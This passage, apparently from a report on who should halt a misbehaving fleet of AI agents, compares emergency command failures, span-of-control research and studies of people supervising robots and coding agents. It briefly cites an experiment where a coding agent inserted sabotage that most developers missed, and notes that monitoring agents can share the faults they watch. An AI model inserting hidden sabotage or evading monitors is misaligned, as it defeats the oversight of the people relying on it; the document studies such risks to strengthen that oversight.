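ASIS International reported that many of the same failures had already occurred in real emergencies or in exercises designed to test the procedures. The services had evidently practised enough to discover the faults but had not corrected them. Saunders thought JESIP had never entered their "muscle memory", and a commentary in The Conversation suggests that responders with strong loyalties to their own service fell back on its habits under stress. Staff at firms that rehearse a joint halt once a year could well fall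 back on their own firm's habits too.

Saunders believed that things "could and should have been very different" if JESIP had worked. But he found that 20 of the 22 victims had injuries they could not have survived (BBC, 2022). A better response might have saved one of the other two. The inquiry accepted that the last victim, an eight-year-old girl, was highly unlikely to have lived even with better treatment. The failures probably mattered more to the hundreds of injured people who waited for help.

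One of Saunders's recommendations would transfer well to a group of firms. He wanted the services to assess risk jointly, but recognised that one may know more about the scene than the others. The others would then need a good reason not to accept its assessment, Alalouff reports. In the wholesaler's case, the other firms would need a good reason to reject the assessment of whichever firm could see what the agents were doing, whatever its size or legal standing. Greater Manchester's services have since adopted a shared radio channel and placed a liaison officer beside the police duty officer, according to Professional Security.

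Sexton's overload suggests that the wholesaler would be wise to give the job of stopping the agents to somebody with no other duties during the emergency. A person who also has to telephone every supplier and brief the directors may be delayed in stopping them.

### Nobody in command at Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The first police officers to arrive soon retreated from his gunfire. Officers confronted and killed him 77 minutes after the first of them arrived, according to American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024). The US Justice Department reviewed the response at the request of the town's mayor at the time.

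Its reviewers considered the retreat the most significant failure. They also criticised the leaders of the city police, the school district's police, the county sheriff's office and the state's Department of Public Safety for having "demonstrated no urgency for establishing a command and control structure" (quoted by The Blaze). As a result, officers in the hallway and around the school had little or no direction, and information passed poorly between them. *DOJ cites 'unimaginable horror' and 'cascading failures' in scathing Uvalde shooting report* (Bruggeman and Mallin, 2024) adds that the reviewers found insufficient planning and major departures from established practice for dealing with an active gunman.

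Unlike in New York, where too many people gave orders, almost nobody did at Uvalde. Having four agencies at Uvalde may have made this worse, because each leader could assume that another was in charge. The same thing could happen when several firms can each stop part of a fleet. The cloud company might see the wholesaler's name on the account and assume that the wholesaler's staff were already dealing with the problem, while those staff assumed that the provider's monitors would have caught anything serious.

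Under the ICS rule that the first qualified officer to arrive takes command, Uvalde would have had a commander within minutes, though not necessarily a good one. A weak commander may be worse than none if other officers defer to that person instead of acting on their training. An equivalent rule for AI agents would need to specify who is qualified at each firm, because the first person to notice the fault may be a supplier's clerk.

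### Late warnings in Los Angeles

Fires in Los Angeles County in January 2025 killed more than 30 people and forced almost 250,000 to leave their homes. The county's supervisors commissioned the McChrystal Group, a consultancy, to examine how its agencies had warned residents. The group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers the Eaton and Palisades fires and the work of several county bodies, including the fire and sheriff's departments.

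Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that the reviewers attributed delays in evacuation warnings to a lack of resources and outdated policies for sending emergency alerts. Neighbourhoods were already burning as residents waited. WaterISAC's *Eaton and Palisades Fire AAR Highlights Resource Shortages* (2025), a note for water utilities, also lists staffing shortages and gaps in real-time information sharing. *Forged in Fire* (2026), written by Sutton, Treloar and colleagues for the McChrystal Group, describes how hard it is to align decisions across many agencies under extreme pressure.

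An evacuation warning, like a halt, quickly loses its value if it is delayed. Staff need to know whose approval is required to send one and how much evidence is enough, and an outdated policy can leave them trying to find out both. The wholesaler, for example, might have a policy from when it ran ten agents that requires a director's signature before anyone suspends purchasing. That rule would do little harm with ten agents placing a few orders a day, but three hundred could spend a great deal while someone tried to wake the director.

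### BP's seat in the oil spill command

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and left an oil well open on the floor of the Gulf of Mexico. BP was the responsible party, the company legally answerable for the spill. Three days after the explosion, the Coast Guard set up a regional headquarters for the response in Louisiana. The headquarters eventually included federal officials, four states and BP, according to *Unified Command*, a page archived by the drilling industry association IADC. Admiral Thad Allen, as National Incident Commander, coordinated the federal agencies and handled questions from politicians and the press.

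By law, the Coast Guard directed the response and oversaw the polluter's efforts, while the polluter paid, as Defense Media Network explains. BP (2013) also accepted that the Coast Guard had ultimate authority. Their roles were harder to separate in practice. Most government responders had a BP counterpart, and BP employees worked throughout the command on everything from waste management to environmental assessment, sometimes supervising Coast Guard staff. IADC's *BP's Role*, which reproduces text from the archive of the national commission on the spill, describes the company and the government as "co-combatants" and acknowledges that this created some confusion.

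BP took part in the response because it had the engineers, the ships and the plans of the well. The Coast Guard could give BP orders, but BP had no tested method of stopping a blowout in deep water except drilling a relief well, which takes months. It improvised other methods, which did not stop the flow until mid-July. A government with the power to order an AI company to halt a fleet could face the same problem if the company had never built or tested a way to do it.

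The Coast Guard's own review of the BP spill response judged the shared command favourably. It found that the Incident Command System had worked as intended, that Coast Guard and BP staff had worked together effectively, and that there was no evidence of collusion between them, according to a summary by Bud's Offshore Energy (2011). The review team's vice chairman, a retired Coast Guard admiral, later told a task force that the organisation had operated effectively despite what much of the public believed, according to JOIFF, a body for industrial emergency responders. The main criticism was of planning. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* acknowledges that the spill exposed deficiencies in preparing for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well.

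A company can be a biased source of information even without collusion. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress by giving it misleading information about how fast the oil was flowing. The size of the leak affected both the response and BP's eventual fines, so BP could have a strong reason to understate the damage even while cooperating fully on cleaning beaches.

Like BP, an AI company helping to command the response to its own failure would have both relevant knowledge and a stake in the outcome. Lost revenue and the prospect of lawsuits would give it reasons to prefer a narrow halt, an early restart and a low estimate of the harm. Outsiders would also find its account harder to check than BP's, because scientists could film the leaking oil and measure the slick, whereas much of the evidence of what agents did may be on the company's own servers.

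Deepwater Horizon is fairly good evidence for including the company in the command, but only under an authority that can overrule it. It does not support leaving the company in sole charge. Who estimates the damage should be decided separately, since the company can operate the controls while someone else counts the bad orders and decides whether the agents are safe to restart.

### Comparing the six responses

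Divided authority failed in different ways in these emergencies. The table compares who was in command, whether orders and warnings arrived, and how well the organisations had prepared.

| Response | Who commanded | Orders and warnings | Plan and practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Fire and police separately | Evacuation orders missed many people | New directive, little joint preparation | Several people commanded, and orders did not arrive |
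| Pentagon, 2001 | County fire department, then a unified command | Evacuation orders arrived, but two rested on false alarms | Frequent joint work and exercises | One fire department kept its own command |
| Manchester Arena, 2017 | An overloaded police officer, with other services working apart | Services did not share vital information | Exercises had exposed faults that remained | The joint plan had not become a habit |
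| Uvalde, 2022 | No effective commander | Officers had little or no direction | Insufficient planning | Nobody took command |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Coast Guard, with BP and the states | Some confusion over BP's role | Poor plans for an open well | No tested way to stop the leak quickly |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Several county agencies shared the work of warning residents | Evacuation warnings came late | Outdated alert policies | The warning did not arrive in time |

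Naming a commander in advance would probably have helped most at Uvalde. It would have helped less in New York, where the mayor's directive already provided for one, and it could not have closed BP's well. Laws or contracts specifying who may halt a fleet would likewise address only some of these weaknesses. That person would still need a working control and a reliable way to reach whoever operates it.

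### How far to trust the reviewers

Reviewers know how the emergency ended. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged "the unfair perspective afforded by hindsight" before its account of New York. Critics have condemned the advice to stay in the South Tower more than any other decision that day, but nobody giving it appears to have imagined a second plane, and evacuating thousands of people was also dangerous. After a bad night at the wholesaler, the first absurd order will look like an obvious reason to halt the agents, even though staff may have seen a dozen odd orders that month that turned out to be harmless.

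Governments also tend to commission reviews of disasters rather than ordinary successes. According to the Coast Guard's summary, the US system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 oil spills a year since 1990, and hardly any of those can have been reviewed as closely. If commanders were also confused at many of the spills that ended well, confusion would explain less about the ones that ended badly. Even in New York, the Commission found that poor coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians. Excluding responders and people on the planes, it could identify where in the complex 2,052 of the dead had worked, and only 110 of them had worked below the floors that the planes hit.

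Organisations under review often commission, fund or check the review. New York's fire department requested McKinsey's study, and Los Angeles County's supervisors ordered the review of their own agencies. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, paid for the Arlington report, and senior representatives of the organisations involved validated the draft. Their validation may have corrected errors but may also have softened criticism. The McChrystal Group now advertises its own Los Angeles review as having helped to transform the county's emergency response.

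Two reviews that agree may have relied on the same evidence. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill sat in on the interviews for the Coast Guard's review, so the two reviews are not fully independent. A commentator in Maritime Reporter (2011) praised the Coast Guard's reviewers but noted that they were bound by a mandate that did not apply to outsiders. The Manchester inquiry was more independent of the services it criticised, but it too studied a single event with no comparison group.

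The recommendations are weaker evidence than the timelines. A radio log can show that an order went out on the wrong channel, but nobody can rerun the emergency to test whether using the right one would have changed the outcome. The Manchester inquiry made 149 recommendations and the Arlington report made 235. The Arlington report left its recommendations unranked so that people with operational duties and budgets could decide which mattered most.

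## Studies of incident command and span of control

After-action reviews cover one emergency at a time, usually one that went badly. Academic researchers have studied ICS across several disasters and in everyday use, which gives a better idea of when it helps. Other researchers have measured how many robots, and more recently how many AI agents, one person can supervise. Their results matter because a person with the right to halt a fleet must first notice that it is misbehaving.

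### Field research on ICS

The best-known academic defence of ICS is a 2001 study of a single fire department by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts. Organisation theorists had long held that bureaucracies, with their fixed roles, ranks and procedures, cope badly when conditions change quickly. Bigley and Roberts found that the department's use of ICS, which has all of these features, produced temporary organisations that were both flexible and reliable. They thought this was possible because responders can adjust the hierarchy to suit the emergency (Chang, *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, doctoral dissertation, 2015). The study is good evidence about a practised crew, but it is weak evidence about organisations that have never worked together, because everyone in it belonged to one department and used ICS in daily operations.

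Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams, which look for people trapped in collapsed buildings. The researchers found that ICS worked best when the responders already formed a community and the tasks were routine for them. They then extended the argument to recovery and rebuilding, and concluded that federal efforts to make ICS a comprehensive principle of disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended". That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their cases, which were about rescue.

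In his 2009 case studies of the Incident Command System in several crises, Donald Moynihan treated each response as a network of agencies under a temporary hierarchy. Even under this hierarchy, coordination became harder as more agencies joined, the agencies shared authority in different ways, and trust had to supplement formal control.

By 2016, the US government had required the Incident Command System (ICS) for more than a decade. Jensen and Thompson (2016) compared the samples, methods and results of the studies that dealt directly with ICS, and described this literature as "scant, but widening". Although the researchers had used different methods, their work suggested that the system "may be limited in its usefulness".

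Critics argue that the Incident Command System (ICS) suits trained responders who know one another and are doing familiar work, but helps much less in a catastrophe that brings in strangers. Defenders reply that ICS can expand and change shape, and that people who have used it find it useful. Chang cites a survey in which experienced users in California credited the clear hierarchy, common terms, modular structure, action plans and span of control with improving coordination. These users know the system well, but critics already agree that it works for trained people like them.

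In *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017), Chang gives three reasons why evaluations of ICS conflict: researchers disagree about what kind of system it is, they study disasters of very different sizes, and the responders they study put it into practice differently. Chang tried to settle part of the dispute by analysing two official ICS documents and three online courses, then interviewing 28 people. Chang found that the system combines fixed rules with much room for improvisation, and identified nine points at which responders' decisions push it towards one or the other.

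The defenders' best evidence comes from ordinary fires and the critics' from disasters, so the two sides are largely compatible. A fleet emergency would look more like the disasters, because the wholesaler, its cloud company and the provider have probably never worked together on an incident, and none of them routinely stops three hundred agents at night. Adopting ICS on paper would not change that, though regular joint exercises might.

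### Where the figure of five comes from

The ICS guideline of about five subordinates per supervisor comes from older military and business opinion. In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that the average brain works best when it handles "from three to six other brains". He wanted groups of about three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom, where each person has less responsibility. Around the same time, the president of General Electric said at a dinner that eight or nine people reported to him and that he was reorganising to cut that to four or five.

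Both remarks appear in *Relationship in Organization* (1933, reprinted 1937), in which the management consultant V. A. Graicunas wanted to give this practical wisdom a theoretical basis. He argued that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only the people who report to them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them separately, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and with Harry in Dick's, and people behave differently in company. Finally, he has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which brings the total to six.

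For *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between the subordinates, and *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) relationships with groups of them. Added together, these give

*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1)

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total | Total on Graicunas's lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
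| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |

The lower count treats Dick and Harry's relationship as one instead of two, and counts each group once. Graicunas preferred the higher count as the safer standard. By that count, a fifth subordinate more than doubles the number of relationships but enlarges the workforce by only a quarter. He concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

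The arithmetic is correct, but it cannot produce a limit without an independent measure of how many relationships a person can manage. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group ones. Those are the numbers for four subordinates, so he had assumed the answer. His other argument was that most people can repeat only about six digits after hearing them once, but that tests memory rather than the ability to manage. For the wholesaler's 300 agents, his formula gives a 93-digit number of relationships, far more than anyone could consider, but supervising the agents does not require considering every possible grouping of them.

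His exception for routine work is more useful. He thought the cross and group relationships mattered much less when subordinates rarely had to deal with one another in their work, so a supervisor could manage more people. A British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) adds that the principle does not apply at the lowest level of supervision in business, where people do repetitive work and managers control it through individual output figures.

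The wholesaler's agents fit this exception only on a normal night. Each watches its own products, but they share a price feed, a budget and a model, so their work becomes closely connected when the feed fails.

There is very little direct evidence for a fixed span of control. Bigley and Roberts, Buck and colleagues, and Moynihan studied ICS as a whole, and none of them compared supervisors with five subordinates to supervisors with ten. Responders in Chang's interviews used the general rule but also adjusted the span to the complexity of the disaster. Five is probably a sensible starting point for human crews under stress, but an organisation with good reason to use another number would not be contradicting a research finding.

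### Fan-out

Robotics researchers start from time instead of a fixed ratio. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", since most of the work is mental and hard to time.) The formula is

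fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it works, its supervisor can attend to ten other agents for 2 minutes each, making eleven in total.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) refined the formula to account for whether a robot keeps working while its operator deals with it. A car is nearly always moving while someone steers it, but a factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up. If each of the eleven agents stops during its 2 minutes of attention, the supervisor still oversees eleven, but only ten are working at any moment.

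Even on these assumptions, eleven agents is an upper limit. The supervisor is busy for all 22 minutes, so an agent that needs help early has to wait, and the agents after it may have to wait too. Interaction time also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out the problem and giving the command, and the first two take longer with more robots. An operator who needs 2 minutes per agent with three agents may need 4 minutes with eleven, which would reduce the fan-out from eleven to six.

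Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a simulated robot at random in a maze, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. The times were much longer than in actual use, where operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave it shorter tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. A vendor that times its agents on clean test tasks could overestimate neglect time in the same way.

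### Experiments with robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula by having eight people in a room race for prizes, because some of the students they had first paid individually had not tried very hard. Each person had 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze, most of which was hidden until a robot explored it. The "simple" robots stopped at any obstacle, the "bounce" robots tried to get around it, and the "plan" robots worked out a route through whatever they could see nearby. The table gives the average number of robots that each person kept active.

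| Robot | Dense maze (35% obstacles) | Easier maze (22% obstacles) | Dense maze, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

People had 18 robots available but kept at most about nine moving on average. That average varied roughly eightfold with the robot, the maze and the screen, so a universal ratio of robots to people looks doubtful. In a further race, tripling the speed of the simple robots cut the average from 2.54 to 0.89, because faster robots reach their next problem sooner. People could not keep even one robot moving all the time. AI agents can work much faster than people, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that greater autonomy can shorten the time for intervention while giving each supervisor more systems to watch.

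These races measured activity and speed, and did not produce an error rate that would apply to an emergency. The simulated robots also never crashed or broke down. A person may keep nine robots moving without being able to tell that one is doing something harmful.

Field trials with physical robots gave similarly small limits when operators directed each robot individually. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers sixteen search-and-rescue missions in which operators directed teams of three or four robots around obstacles and roadblocks. One operator said that with four, five or six robots "you literally cannot micromanage too many agents at all". Another put the limit at four for a half-hour mission. These are opinions from a small group, but the operators had just completed the missions.

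A large part of the difficulty is choosing which robot to help. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that people lose this ability as the number of robots rises. They recorded which robot a person chose to help when there were only a few, trained a model on those choices, and used it to pick the robot that the person would probably choose from a larger group. Such a system could help the wholesaler's supervisor find the agent in most trouble, but it could not give the supervisor more time if every agent were in equal trouble.

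One operator can handle far more machines when not directing them one by one. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the workload of swarm commanders during field exercises that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran at army training sites built to resemble towns. A commander chose a "play", a prepared manoeuvre for a group of vehicles, and made small adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University. Commanders reported their workload and stress every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors.

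*One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering Technology) reports that commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. So one trained person can direct a hundred machines using commands prepared in advance. Such overload would be more worrying in a fleet emergency, because an agent can make many purchases in a few minutes.

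*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) also casts doubt on a fixed limit. It reports that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight robots, after which extra robots added little. In its own experiments with large swarms of very simple robots, some tasks had no plateau.

### People supervising AI agents

*Symbiotic AI* (2025) still listed how many AI agents one person can supervise as an open question. The best evidence since then comes from programmers, who now often run several coding agents at once. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who did this regularly. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time, and their usual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one person sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. All 14 found coordination and monitoring a burden. They most consistently missed errors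 and requests for clarification, the two signals that called for immediate action.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, automatic logs and a dashboard that flags agents in need of attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes per project. On average, they ran 3.25 agents at peak with the tool and 2.31 without it, and completed 5.69 of six tasks with it and 4.19 without. They rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.19 out of 7 with the tool and 3.63 without it.

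The tool did not significantly improve participants' sense of being in control or their ratings of whether their interventions had successfully redirected an agent, which averaged 3.94 without it and 4.13 with it. One participant admitted to inspecting the work less deeply with the tool, and another described giving up an "internal representation" of what each agent was doing. Better dashboards may therefore help people notice an agent that stops or asks for help without helping them judge one that appears to be working normally. The wholesaler's agents would appear normal because they would be placing orders as usual.

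The study was small and the participants did not have to review the code, so it could not measure how often they missed mistakes. Long and colleagues cite a more direct test, an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the agent's particular work.

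A survey of 86 deployed systems, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such frequent intervention limits neglect time and therefore fan-out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, most of them at one company, and acknowledges that they delegated fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional. Research on people supervising AI agents thus mostly concerns a handful of agents, short jobs and software that someone can inspect afterwards. Supervising hundreds of agents individually would probably be harder, but these studies did not test it.

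### Staffing a fleet of 600

Suppose the wholesaler doubles its fleet to 600 agents and wants people to supervise all of them. At five to a supervisor, it needs 120 people to watch the agents, 24 to supervise those people, 5 above them and 1 at the top, or 150 in all. If it uses fan-out instead, with 20 minutes of neglect time and 2 minutes of interaction, each person can watch 11 agents, so about 55 people would be enough, not counting their managers or other shifts.

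Both arrangements assume that the agents need help at different times, but when the price feed fails, they all need it at once. A supervisor with 11 agents attends to the first immediately, the second after 2 minutes and the last after 20. That delay is within the half hour that OpenAI allows its responders to rule out a false alarm, but the last agent keeps buying until the supervisor reaches it.

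The table estimates the harm by assuming that each agent places one bad order a minute until someone attends to it and, optimistically, that every supervisor notices the problem at once. In the last row, one person instead spends 2 minutes examining a single agent, realises that the others share its fault and pauses the whole group.

| Arrangement | People watching agents | Longest wait for an agent | Bad orders before all agents stop |
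|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor for 5 agents | 120 | 8 minutes | 2,400 |
| One supervisor for 11 agents | 55 | 20 minutes | About 6,000 |
| One person who can pause the whole group | 1 | 2 minutes | 1,200 |

Even 120 people acting on agents one at a time let through twice as many bad orders as one person who could pause the whole group. Hiring more supervisors shortens the wait, but the wholesaler would need 300 of them, with two agents each, to cut the longest wait to 2 minutes. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who studied how one operator manages several robots, explicitly assume that the robots perform independent tasks. Fan-out depends on that assumption. It has failed here, and better staffing cannot restore it, because agents that share a model, a data feed and a budget stop being independent when one of those goes wrong.

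Supervising agents one at a time fails when they share a fault, so a fleet needs commands that act on whole groups. It also needs group-wide alarms, because only the total of the agents' orders looks wrong. Supervisors' attention is more useful for work that varies between agents, such as an unusual request from a supplier.

Agents should be grouped by what they share. If all the buying agents depend on one price feed, someone should be able to pause every agent that uses it. Grouping them by warehouse would be convenient on ordinary days, but in an emergency the person in charge would have to pause one warehouse after another while the rest kept buying. An agent may belong to several groups, based on its tools, account or model version. The hospital deliveries should stay outside the buying group.

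The DARPA exercises offer some support for group commands, since the commanders managed over 100 vehicles by choosing plays. But they had trained with those plays, which were for carrying out a mission. The exercises did not test whether a commander can recognise an unfamiliar fault across the whole swarm and stop it within 2 minutes. This would be worth testing with AI agents, and a company could do so at fairly low cost by injecting a false price into a simulated fleet and timing the response.

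### Where the comparison with human subordinates fails

Several participants in the studies by Long and colleagues compared supervising agents to managing people. One engineering manager checked on agents much as in a daily team meeting, asking whether each was approaching its task sensibly. This habit seems useful, but the researchers caution that supervising people also relies on relationships, mutual accountability and professional development. They leave open whether training based on human management would help.

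Human subordinates also make different mistakes from one another, which gives a large team some protection against shared errors that a large fleet of agents may lack. If a supervisor gives five experienced buyers a price list with a misplaced decimal point, there is a fair chance that one of them will object, which is enough to alert the others. Three hundred copies of the same model, given the same instructions and list, are much more likely to make the same mistake together.

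The pyramid also relies on competent middle managers. *OrchVis* (2025) argues that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of groups they direct, and proposes giving the managers' job to an orchestrating agent that would supervise the others and summarise their work for them. This could save a lot of reading, but the orchestrating agent can also fail. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of long coding tasks, lists cases in which the lead agent did not monitor the agents it had started or did not repair their failed work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that detecting a problem does not prevent it. If the wholesaler's supervising agent reads the same faulty price feed, it will probably approve the orders.

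In one respect, software is easier to command than people. A fire chief who wants hundreds of firefighters out of a building has to reach every crew and be believed, as the evacuation of the North Tower showed. But the wholesaler can stop 600 of its agents from buying by revoking a single credential, provided its engineers have made every order depend on that credential.

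## Emergency halts in aviation, finance and heavy industry

Airlines, stock markets and refineries already have ways to stop a large system quickly, and most have rules on who may use them and who may start the system again. Several of those rules followed disasters in which people stopped the system too late or in a way that did more harm.

### The order to land every aircraft

On 11 September 2001 Ben Sliney was working his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) command centre in Virginia, which oversees US air traffic. Regional controllers acted first, with Boston stopping departures and New York closing its airspace at 9:05. Soon afterwards a manager at the command centre asked FAA headquarters whether to stop take-offs nationwide. Executives were still discussing the question at 9:25, when the command centre gave the order anyway, according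 to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*.

At 9:42 the command centre learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Sliney ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had done before. About 4,500 planes landed safely, and by 12:16 only military and essential emergency flights were left in US airspace.

At a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), a commissioner suggested that, on one level, neither the national stop on take-offs nor the order to land had been Sliney's decision to make. Sliney replied, "I believed I had the authority", and explained that his job was to keep the airspace safe. He described the national stop as a natural extension of the regional ones, and said that the order to land came from the advice of his supervisors and specialists. He therefore relied on a general responsibility and a familiar procedure. He testified that the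 decisions had neither helped nor hurt his career.

The FAA handled another urgent decision that morning much less well. At about 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93, a hijacked airliner. The command centre told them that people well above them had to decide. When it raised the matter with headquarters thirteen minutes later, an official there said that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked for military help before the plane crashed at 10:03. Fighters might not have reached it in time, but the delay shows what can happen when a decision has to wait for senior people who are busy elsewhere.

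The military could also clear the sky. General Ralph Eberhart, who was responsible for North American air defence, could take control of the airspace under a procedure designed for an attack by Soviet bombers. He testified that using it at once would have made things worse. The military could not have kept four or five thousand planes apart with its radars, and the procedure called for switching off the navigation aids the planes needed to land. Around 11:00 he put a modified version into effect, which left the FAA directing traffic and let police and medical flights continue.

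The transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, decided when to reopen the airspace, and reopening it took two days. On 12 September he let diverted flights finish their journeys, but only after airports and airlines had introduced strict security measures, according to PBS NewsHour's *Limited Flights Resume* (2001). He reopened the airspace generally at 11 a.m. the next day, according to USINFO (2001), but airports rejoined in stages. The first public list of airports with certified security had 52 names and grew to at least 200 within three hours, according to AIN (2007). Foreign airlines stayed out until they could show that they met the new requirements, according to FlightGlobal.

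### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On 13 March 2019 the FAA barred US airlines from flying the model and closed US airspace to it, though planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA acted before investigators had established a cause, but Perez notes that it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the plane. China had done so two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. Each authority controls its own airspace, so they could stop flights there without waiting for the FAA.

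The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX set no date for the plane's return. The agency lifted it in November 2020, after twenty months, and required airlines to make specified corrections to each aircraft before flying it again. The fault lay in how an automated control system interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so the remedy included new software and new training. The FAA did much the same in 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents and let airlines resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

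The return to service did not depend on finishing the accident investigation in either case. The wholesaler could likewise reasonably restart its buying agents once it had added a reliable check on prices and cancelled the bad orders, even if nobody yet knew why the feed had failed. A fixed one-hour pause would be simpler, but the feed might still be wrong when the pause ended.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

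Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 its staff installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held old code that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. When the market opened on 1 August, the server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

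Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before trading began, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

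Knight's engineers then tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting from the market first would have stopped the losses whatever the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this system.

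Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight is probably the closest precedent for the wholesaler, since each of its orders also looked like ordinary business on its own. But Knight had an easier problem, because it controlled all eight servers.

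Under European Union rules that took effect in January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange. Its compliance staff must always be able to use the function or reach someone who can. Exchanges must also have a kill function, which they can use when a firm cannot cancel its own orders and asks for help, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. This gives an outsider a backup control without making it responsible for the firm's trading. Neither kill function reverses completed trades.

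US stock exchanges also halt trading automatically. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. Trading resumes after a set time because the halts are meant to let people reconsider their orders, and there may be nothing to repair.

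Automatic halts can also cause problems when many take effect at once. Separate rules pause trading in a single share or fund after a sharp price move. On 24 August 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Similarly, if a wholesaler put automatic limits on each of its agents, stopping some might leave the others working with incomplete inventory figures.

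### The platforms that kept pumping

On 6 July 1988 an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Pipelines connected Piper to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Their managers knew that Piper was on fire but did not stop production at once, and Claymore kept pumping oil for about an hour. The public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, which reported in 1990, criticised both managers for not shutting down sooner.

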